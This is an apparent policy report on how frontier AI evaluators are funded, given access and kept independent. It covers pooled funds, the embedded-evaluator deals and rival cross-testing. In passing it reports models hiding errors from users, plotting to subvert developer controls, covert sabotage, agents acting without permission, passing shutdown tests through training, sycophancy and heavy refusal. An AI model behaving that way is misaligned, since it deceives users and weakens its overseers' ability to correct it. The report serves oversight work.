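The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed, but two results offer clues. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. At plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can keep a higher fee without doing more work, or hand some of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins business. And an auditor assigned at random will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost.

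### From factories to frontier models

The experiment is most useful for AI as evidence that the same firms reported more truthfully when someone other than the client chose them, paid them properly and checked their work. Gujarat's old rules show that certification and rotation may achieve little if the client still hires the auditor. Koivula and Tlaie sensibly want evaluators to rotate between AI companies after a set period, but those rules already limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant.

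Checking an evaluator's results is much harder with a frontier model. In Gujarat, the second team could take a sample from the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Two honest evaluators of a model may get different results because they used different prompts or because the developer changed the model between their tests. If a pool paid evaluators for agreeing with a second evaluator, they would have a reason to copy that evaluator's methods, and the pool would lose the advantage of using several approaches.

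A better check might be to test the evaluators. A pool could occasionally give them a model that its developer had trained to have a known fault, and record which evaluators found it. This would be expensive, and the faulty model could be dangerous if somebody stole or released it. Evaluators who knew that a new flagship model was due might also guess which one was real. But the test would measure whether an evaluator can find a fault, which a second opinion can't do if both evaluators miss the same one.

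Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. AI evaluators specialise, so a test may have only one or two suitable candidates. If only one group can do the work, random assignment changes nothing, but a fixed fee and a rule against dismissal could still protect that group. A pool could also pay for a second team to learn the subject in advance.

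Evaluators may need longer assignments too. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about the client, as financial auditors do. An evaluator that has learned a developer's tools can start the next test sooner, but it will also know the developer's staff better, which makes it harder to stay impartial.

The Gujarat plants cut pollution because they feared a regulator that could shut them down. An honest report on an AI model will have less effect if nobody can delay or restrict the model. The report could still inform customers, courts and the developer's own board, but the Gujarat results are no evidence that informing them would be enough.

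The reform also did not get every plant audited. In each of the two years, about 30% of plants under the new system submitted no report, roughly the same share as before the experiment. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits under the old system. An AI developer that can decline an evaluation can avoid scrutiny in the same way, however well a pool chooses and pays the evaluator.

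### Who pays AI evaluators now

AI evaluators have several sources of income. Some, such as SecureBio, charge the developer for at least some tests. METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks from frontier AI systems, including for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of a model.

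AI companies subsidise some of METR's general research and engineering, because METR uses the free tokens they provide for that work as well as for testing their models. Few people would consider the tokens used for testing a bribe, since METR has to use a model to test it. With enough donations, METR could buy tokens for released models, but it would still depend on developers for access to unreleased ones, so turning down their money does not make an evaluator fully independent.

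Donations pay for most of the rest. METR's *Updates* report about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. CNBC reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because commitments are promises that may cover several years, but METR clearly has much more money to plan with than before. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

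Donor funding also lets an evaluator test a model without the developer's invitation. METR has published assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement. An evaluator funded by developers' fees would have had no one to pay for that work.

Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, gives an example of such testing by FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly for the same thing. After FAR.AI disclosed the result, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge gave this example while recommending a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, so it had a reason to present the work favourably. The grant was for evaluations that FAR.AI was developing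 for a consortium serving the EU AI Office, which enforces Europe's AI rules. Private donors were therefore paying for part of the preparation for public enforcement.

Donors can have conflicts of interest too. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rule is useful because many employees hold shares that could lose value after an unfavorable evaluation. As worded there, it does not mention former employees or outside investors, who may hold the same shares.

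Dependence on one donor is another risk. In *Funders*, Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, lists more than $26 million from a single foundation, Coefficient Giving, in 2026. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the foundation's main funders, was among the investors Anthropic named when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. No evidence suggests that this affected Epoch AI's results, but an evaluator must disclose such links to its readers, just as it would a developer's fee.

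A donor may also prefer evidence of danger. Many people who fund AI safety do so because they believe AI is very dangerous, so an evaluator that kept finding little danger might worry about its next grant. This would bias results in the opposite direction from a developer's fee. The two biases would not cancel out, because they would affect different evaluators, and readers would see two groups of evaluators that disagree.

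Anthropic pays for some of its outside testing. In September 2026 it announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. It said it would fund Accenture's work directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also said METR and other non-profits planned to use their own funds to try parts of the same approach.

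The Accenture contract is a plain case of developer-pays, since Anthropic chose the evaluator and pays it. Accenture could withstand losing one client more easily than a small non-profit could, but the team doing the work and the careers of its managers may still depend on the contract. Anthropic's reason for paying is fair but limited: no pooled fund existed, and waiting for one would have meant less testing. Its stated preference for pooled or government money would be more convincing if Anthropic set a date for ending direct payment.

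### Pooled funding and its own weaknesses

Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay evaluators. Leading developers would each contribute a small share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. Companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Large American companies pay their financial auditors fees in the same range, and $10 million is about three-quarters of the contributions METR received in 2024. The fund would decide who counts as an independent evaluator, approve methods, and give evaluators a protected way to report interference.

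Under the formula, a developer that builds its own data centres counts them as capital spending, but one that rents computing power from a cloud company does not count the rent, so two developers could train equally capable models and pay very different amounts. A charge based on the computing power used for training, whether owned or rented, would be fairer but harder to verify.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of payment for evaluators: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry-wide levy, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, or some combination of these. They don't recommend any of them yet because there is so little evidence on which works best. Payment by business users resembles the investor-pays system for bond ratings and would probably have the same weakness, with each user waiting for another to pay. Users would also have little reason to pay for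 tests of harm to strangers.

Pooling the developers' money doesn't remove their influence if they control the pool. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could provide the first money, and that an independent non-profit should run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. This would stop one developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator directly. But all the developers might prefer cheaper tests, narrower questions and evaluators who don't cause trouble, and a fund that depended on their goodwill would be under pressure from all of them to provide these.

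The threat to leave matters especially if contributions are voluntary. If five developers each provide a fifth of the money, one that dislikes its evaluation can threaten to withdraw 20% of the fund's income. That is less than the 60% or more that an evaluator might get from one large client, but still enough to worry the fund's managers. If the largest developer pays the most, its threat is the strongest.

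A compulsory levy would remove this threat. After Enron's collapse, the US Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies and required those companies to help pay for it through a levy. The companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the levy protects the board's income but not the auditors' independence. A levy for AI would need to cover the evaluations themselves. Politicians could still try to influence the fund through its budget or governing board, though fixed terms for board members would make that harder.

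The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for what an honest and well-run central pool for paying auditors can do, but it did not test whether an industry would set up such a pool or refrain from interfering with it. The researchers raised the money for the pool, so the plants did not have to fund their own audits, and the people who assigned the auditors had no stake in the plants.

A pool also has to decide when a developer may refuse its assigned evaluator. A developer may have good reason to refuse if the evaluator's staff own shares in a rival, or if the evaluator's computer security is too weak for an unreleased model. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably ask what has changed since.

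If developers could refuse an evaluator without giving a reason, they could again shop for a lenient one. Suppose an evaluator is drawn at random from a pool of three, and the developer knows which is the most lenient. With no right to refuse, the developer has a one in three chance of getting that evaluator. If it can refuse once and have another drawn from the remaining two, its chance rises to two in three, and a second refusal would make it certain.

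The pool could instead let developers refuse an evaluator only on listed grounds, such as a financial conflict or a specific security weakness, and have someone outside the developer decide whether the objection is valid. It could also publish the number of refusals by each developer. Evaluators should be able to turn down assignments too, since a group without the right expertise would test the model poorly. But if several qualified evaluators turned down the same developer, the fund would need to find out why.

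Setting the fee takes as much care as assigning the evaluator. A flat fee per model rewards an evaluator for doing less work on the difficult ones, and a daily rate rewards working slowly. Gujarat combined a flat fee with repeat measurements and a bonus for accuracy. The flat fee and repeat measurements would be simple to copy only for tests that a second team can repeat. For open-ended work, such as experts questioning a model by hand, a pool would probably have to pay for an agreed number of days and have other specialists review how the evaluator used them.

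## Access, publication rights and business ties

Even an evaluator that takes no payment from developers, such as METR, needs their permission to examine an unreleased model. Developers also control access to training records and staff, and the contract gives them control over much of what the evaluator may publish.

Losing access to models can harm an evaluator as much as losing a fee. If a non-profit divides its time equally among four developers' unreleased models, and one developer stops inviting it after a harsh report, it loses a quarter of its work. Donors may then doubt that it is worth supporting, and researchers who joined to study new models early may leave. Even if a pooled fund paid all the non-profit's bills, this pressure would remain unless developers also had to give access to whichever evaluator the fund sent.

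The pressure may be greatest on embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for months with some of its employees' access. They can learn far more than an outsider who sends prompts to a finished model, but they also rely on the developer for more, including introductions to staff and permission to report what staff tell them.

### Promises of employee-like access

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The phrase is vague, because a salesperson and an engineer at the same company see different files. METR suggested a more precise benchmark in October. Mother Jones reports that METR wanted independent researchers, ideally,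 to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Anthropic named a partner first, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which promised staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, access "comparable to an employee's". They would follow models through training, see how the company decides to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. They could also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. In September many details were still undecided, and Anthropic noted that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

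OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. According to its announcement, the four have quite different jobs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and ITPro quote much of the announcement.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with relevant training data and records, and approved staff |
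| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a separate assessment of monitoring is planned | Versions of the model saved during the run, with records of training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment evaluations miss or could do better | Approved models, safety documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

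METR may set its own priorities within the agreed run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and it means OpenAI has three outside evaluators and a useful contractor.

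Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for its successors to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims.

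These terms give less access than an employee has, but much more than OpenAI had allowed a few months before. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit got two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six days. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will put in roughly 500 person-days, compared with 18 on site for those three investigators. The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

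Access to training records can also answer questions that testing cannot. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, who gave the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. In his view, an evaluator needs the records to find out whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test. If it did, the model would keep passing however often the evaluator ran the test, and the passes would be weak evidence that it doesn't resist shutdown.

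### Whom evaluators may question

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If other employees approach Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce, too, may speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams. A developer with that power could accept an evaluator known for its rigour but keep out its most sceptical researcher.

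Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Employees, she said, "help you find your blind spots." She also objected that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

The choice of interviewees can determine whether an evaluator learns of a problem. Suppose 100 people worked on a training run and five of them know about a serious problem. An evaluator who interviews 20 people chosen at random has a 68% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company chooses the 20, the chance could be anything from 0% to 100%, and readers of the final report can't tell which. The company could leave out all five without meaning to hide anything, for example by picking senior managers because they explain things well when only junior engineers had seen the problem.

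The right to suggest names helps only if the evaluator knows whom to suggest, and internal messages are an obvious way to find out, so the two restrictions make each other worse. The rule about employees who contact the evaluator first may do even more harm, because someone who takes a concern to an outsider has often already tried management or is afraid to.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to set some limits. Staff messages contain personal matters, customers' information and secrets unrelated to safety, and engineers have limited time for interviews. But it could exclude those kinds of information and let the evaluator choose what else to read and whom to interview. For example, after somebody had removed the private messages, Apollo could search the rest of what a training team wrote about one run, then choose people from that team to interview.

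OpenAI told critics that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, that evaluators can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use.

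The point about standards is true, and Anthropic had made it two months earlier. It explains why the four agreements differ from one another, but not why they are narrower than Altman's promise, which was itself a loose standard. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose its evaluators well, but he noticed that its announcement cited the White House accord and left out Altman's pledge. To him this looks like a retreat from the stronger of the two commitments, and he hopes he is wrong.

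Anthropic's promise is broader on paper, but this doesn't mean Faculty will see more than Apollo. Anthropic described its intentions before the details were settled, while Apollo described the limits of an agreement it had signed. Apollo considered it essential to the deal that OpenAI allow it to explain those limits publicly, and much of the criticism draws on what Apollo disclosed.

### Redaction and the attestation rule

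OpenAI can keep information out of Apollo's reports by withholding it from Apollo or by asking Apollo to redact it from a draft. It may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not do either simply because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions, and its reports will list the questions it could not assess.

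Withholding documents is harder to police than redaction, because Apollo may never learn that a withheld document exists. Apollo has already read any redacted passage, so it can judge how much the omission matters and warn its readers.

The ban on redacting a result merely because it is unfavourable is a good rule, but it is hard to apply when a fact is both embarrassing and confidential. Suppose a secret training method turns out to reward a model for deceiving its users. OpenAI would have a valid reason to remove the description of the method, but readers would then be unable to check Apollo's conclusion. Someone also has to decide whether a particular redaction really protects a secret. A lawyer or engineer employed by neither side, and bound by the same confidentiality terms, could read the disputed passage and rule on it within a week. A slower procedure would let the developer release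 the model before the dispute was settled.

Conversations with staff fall under a stricter rule. Apollo can publish information from them only if it can establish the finding independently or if OpenAI formally attests that it is true. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a planned test. If the test records show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the records are unclear, Apollo must ask OpenAI to attest that the test did not take place. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it may not publish what the engineer said.

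Such a rule can be defended. An engineer may be mistaken, know only some of the facts or hold a grudge, so a formal statement from the company is a firmer basis for a published finding than an informal remark. A company that attests to something false also takes a legal risk that an engineer speaking informally doesn't. Staff may also speak more freely if they know their words won't be published.

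The drawback is that a true statement nobody wrote down reaches the public only if the company agrees. How much the public loses depends on what readers can infer from a refusal. Suppose that 20% of the statements Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to would reveal a serious problem. OpenAI declines 80% of those requests, and also 20% of the harmless ones because it considers them confidential. A reader who learns of a refusal should then put the chance of a serious problem at 50%. If OpenAI instead declined 60% of the harmless requests, a refusal would raise the chance only from 20% to 25%. A developer can therefore make its refusals nearly uninformative by refusing many harmless requests too.

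Apollo could counter this by publishing how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI declined, and the general subject of each. Readers would learn far more from a notice that OpenAI declined to confirm whether a planned test took place than from one that it declined to confirm something about testing, which is presumably why the wording of such notices will cause arguments.

### Standards for judging these arrangements

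AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's list of minimum conditions, covers access, independence and transparency. Evaluators can cite it when a developer offers poor terms, and readers can use it to compare engagements. But its conditions are minimums for outside evaluations in general, so an evaluator could have the required access and still see far less than an employee does.

*Audit Cards* (2025), drawing on 28 earlier works about AI evaluation, proposes that each evaluation report describe the auditor's identity, scope, methods, access and resources, process integrity, and review arrangements. Developers could add this information to their system cards instead of issuing a new document. For an embedded evaluation, the account of the process would include who chose the interviewees and which attestations the company declined, so readers would see these limits next to the findings they affect.

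Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company says on trust. At level 2, they also examine the company itself, see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous checking, and level 4 audits are meant to be reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Writing in early 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 roughly the best existing practice. They recommended it as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

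Most testing before a release, such as SecureBio's few days with GPT-6 Astra, reaches level 1 at best, because the evaluator measures the model but has little chance to check the developer's claims about it. Apollo's pilot has some features of level 2, since the team will examine training records and how OpenAI uses its models internally, but it can't go higher while OpenAI selects the interviewees and decides what to confirm. METR's assessment probably belongs near the same level, with a narrower subject than Apollo's and more freedom within it. Faculty's work might reach level 2 or higher if Anthropic provides everything it described, but Accenture's case also raises questions beyond access.

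### Evaluators with something else to sell

On September 18, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the letter's minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them and accept no payment that depends on its findings.

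Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. In December 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to large companies. The two set up a joint business group, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude. Accenture's consultants therefore earn money when clients adopt the models its evaluators examine.

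Suppose Accenture makes a profit of 10 a year from evaluating Claude and 100 from helping clients to use it. If a harsh report has a 20% chance of halving the consulting profit, it costs Accenture an expected 10, as much as it earns from the evaluation. Paying for the evaluation out of a pooled fund would not change this loss. Nobody at Anthropic would have to make a threat, because clients who read the report might hesitate to use Claude.

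A ban on this tie would work. After Enron's collapse, the US Congress prohibited accounting firms from selling most consulting to the companies they audit, and a similar rule could stop a firm from evaluating any developer whose models it helps to sell. Disclosure would warn readers about the tie without weakening it, and a waiting period makes no sense for ongoing business.

Such a ban would make the shortage of AI evaluators harder to fix. The large consulting firms could train new evaluators faster than non-profits can, but most of them also help clients to adopt AI, often from several developers. Accenture announced a partnership with OpenAI in the same month as the one with Anthropic, so sending its evaluators to OpenAI instead wouldn't solve the problem. A reasonable compromise would set a date, perhaps two years away, by which a firm must choose between selling a developer's models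 and evaluating them. Until then, an evaluator without such ties would repeat part of the firm's work. Anthropic has left room for this. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that the company expects to use several evaluators at once.

According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it believed it could be more valuable without being acquired. As he suggests, this speaks well of Goodfire's motives. But its owners now know that OpenAI, the company they are examining, might one day make them very rich. Goodfire also has a tie to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025.

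A waiting period would suit this case. A developer could promise not to buy an evaluator during an engagement or for a year after it, and the evaluator could disclose earlier acquisition approaches and name its shareholders. The researchers would carry on working, so the field would keep their expertise. If a developer bought Goodfire, the field would lose some of that expertise, because no rival would give Goodfire's staff access to an unreleased model.

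Apollo Research also sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI agents as they work, and says that the tool processes trillions of tokens a month for companies that build or use agents. Customers have more reason to buy monitoring if they believe that models misbehave, so this business could tempt Apollo to exaggerate a danger. A large order from a developer under evaluation would tempt it to understate one. Apollo also displays praise on its home page from OpenAI's chief scientist and an OpenAI co-founder, a small favour that is useful to a company looking for customers.

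The conflict-of-interest policy in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) covers several of these dangers. Apollo asks for market-rate fees, refuses payment that depends on results, and refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This last rule does not mention product sales. Apollo published the policy two months before announcing that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It could update the policy by promising not to sell its tool Watcher to any developer it evaluates. There are only a handful of these developers, so Apollo would lose some revenue but no expertise.

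### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had funded it, but Epoch AI did not disclose this publicly until December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. A contract had prevented Epoch AI from doing so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

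Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping some back so that it could check results independently. It also admitted that it should have been more open. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. The lower score is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had announced and probably used less computing power, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems in the meantime.

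FrontierMath measures ability rather than danger, but a developer could fund a safety test on the same terms. Disclosure from the first day would have prevented most of the problems without any loss of expertise. Readers could have treated the score with more caution, and the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part. Access to the answers should be banned rather than just disclosed, because no reader can work out how much it raised a developer's score. The developer can pay for the questions as long as somebody else keeps the ones used for its official result.

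### Shares, new jobs and friendships

Individual evaluators have their own interests. A former employee who still holds $2 million in a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if a bad report cut their value by 5%. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluations of it. This rule is right but incomplete. As worded, it would allow a person with shares in Anthropic to evaluate OpenAI, even though a finding that hurt OpenAI might make those shares more valuable.

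A complete ban on shares in any frontier developer would close this gap. But shareholders in a private company can often sell only when the company arranges it, so a strict ban could exclude former employees who cannot yet sell. A team of eight biologists, three of whom hold such shares, would lose over a third of its expertise. Evaluators could instead apply the ban only to those who lead an evaluation or sign its conclusions, disclose everyone else's holdings, and require people to sell at the first opportunity.

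Movement between employers is harder to regulate, because it also brought expertise into the field. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, both used to work at OpenAI. People who have trained frontier models know where to look for faults, but they may be examining the work of friends or decisions they helped make.

People also move in the other direction. In 2025 three of Epoch AI's staff left to found Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI models. Its likely customers are the developers whose models Epoch AI evaluates. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer, or sell to it, has a reason to be agreeable long before resigning, and disclosure can't help much because people don't disclose jobs or sales they only hope for.

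Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move from developers to evaluators. How much evaluation capacity this removes depends on how widely the restriction applies. Suppose 300 people evaluate frontier models and 30 a year arrive from developers. If the newcomers couldn't evaluate any models for a year, the field would always be short 30 people, a tenth of its evaluators. If they were barred only from evaluating their former employer's models, they could spend that year on other developers' models, and the field would lose very little capacity.

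It is difficult to delay evaluators' employees from moving to developers in California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, because state law voids most contracts that stop people from taking another job. American accounting law addresses a similar problem by restricting the audit firm rather than the employee. If a company appoints somebody from its audit team as chief executive or to a senior financial post, the firm may not audit that company until a year has passed since the person worked on the audit. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer might have no adequate replacement because there are so few evaluators. It might also welcome the chance to replace a strict evaluator, so the rule would need to let someone else choose the successor.

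Friendships are the hardest ties to regulate. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, The Straits Times reports. Both statements can be true, since people can live together or know each other from the past without any money passing between their employers. Nobody can ban such ties in a field of a few hundred people, many of whom met in the same research groups, and a year's wait doesn't end a friendship. Evaluators can disclose close relationships and keep the people involved away from evaluations those relationships affect. It would also help if a second evaluator from outside this circle, such as a university group or a government institute, examined the same records, though the November agreements would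 require OpenAI's permission for that.

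## Testing shared by rival developers

A rival developer knows how to test a frontier model and doesn't depend on the company under test for fees or future access. It also has a commercial reason to look hard for faults. Rivals can share testing loosely, by running their own tests on each other's models, or tightly, by setting up one body to inspect them all.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

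OpenAI and Anthropic tried the loosest form of shared testing in the summer of 2025. Each ran its in-house tests on the other's released models, and each switched off some of its own filters so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Both published their results on August 27.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the largest test, an agent built on Claude played users in thousands of invented situations, and Claude then scored the conversations. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, sometimes after only a direct question.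 Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models on following instructions, resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), factual accuracy and scheming. The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On the accuracy tests, they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions and were often wrong when they answered.

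Both companies therefore published results in which the rival's models beat their own, which is some evidence of good faith. The tests could still be unfair, and both companies warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the unfamiliar tools in about 6% of conversations, and the software discarded the models' private reasoning between turns. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded more often and so looked more dangerous, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the software, which may have made OpenAI's models look safer than they are.

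The tests' history also biased the results. OpenAI tested how Claude handled conflicting instructions by reusing prompts that people had found while looking for weaknesses in other models, so the test would expose only weaknesses that Claude shared with those models. Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults, and had to alter them to test o3 and o4-mini. Automatic scoring added more uncertainty. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude seemed weaker than o3 until OpenAI accounted for the scoring program's errors.

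A swap of this kind is better for finding blind spots than for ranking companies. It also provides little insulation from commercial competition. All the models were already on sale, so no result could have delayed a release, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the findings came out. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. That is sensible, but two rivals that test each other regularly might learn to go easy on each other, since each knows the other will report on it next. There is no sign that this happened in 2025. Anthropic expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its testing because they take so much organising, and thought that publishing its tests for anyone to use would reach more developers.

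### One outside assessor for four companies

An outside assessor can apply the same process to several rivals without any of them seeing the others' secrets. METR tried this in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessing the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published that May, describes the process and the findings.

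Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited chain of thought, and information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, but METR did not need their approval to publish. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which had required approval.

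The timing was also better. METR assessed the companies over a fixed month instead of testing a particular model before its launch, so nobody had to choose between finishing the assessment and meeting a release date. However, an assessment that isn't tied to a release doesn't stop a dangerous model from being launched.

Because the report covered four companies at once, METR could also let them disclose sensitive facts without being named. It also avoided inviting comparisons between them on safety. Companies may have been more open as a result. But a customer who wants to buy from the safest of the four learns little from such a report, and a company that has taken more care gets no commercial reward for it.

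The weakest part of the process was the right to leave. A company could withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell readers. Suppose that a quarter of companies would receive an alarming private report and that half of those would leave. Only one in seven of the companies in the public report, rather than one in four, would then have received an alarming private report, and the industry would look safer than it was. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists Amazon among the companies with which METR has run pilot risk assessments, but Amazon was not one of the four. Nothing suggests that Amazon withdrew from this exercise, but because METR would not disclose a withdrawal, an outsider can't distinguish a company that left from one that never took part.

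METR takes no money for this work, yet it admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its decisions. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons to, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. Few evaluators are this frank, and the admission makes the report more useful, but a contract naming every company at the start would have helped more.

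METR tentatively planned a similar process for late 2026. In its next exercise, from August 12 to October 29, it examined only Anthropic, looking at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had access to data on unreleased models and interviewed staff. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

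Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might also give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers can't tell how much each mattered. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A second assessor could have read the redacted evidence in confidence and said whether it supported METR's conclusions.

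### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers already have a permanent organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, and the members fund it. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats from outside and worrying new capabilities. The Forum also publishes reports on how its members assess danger, but it leaves the testing to them.

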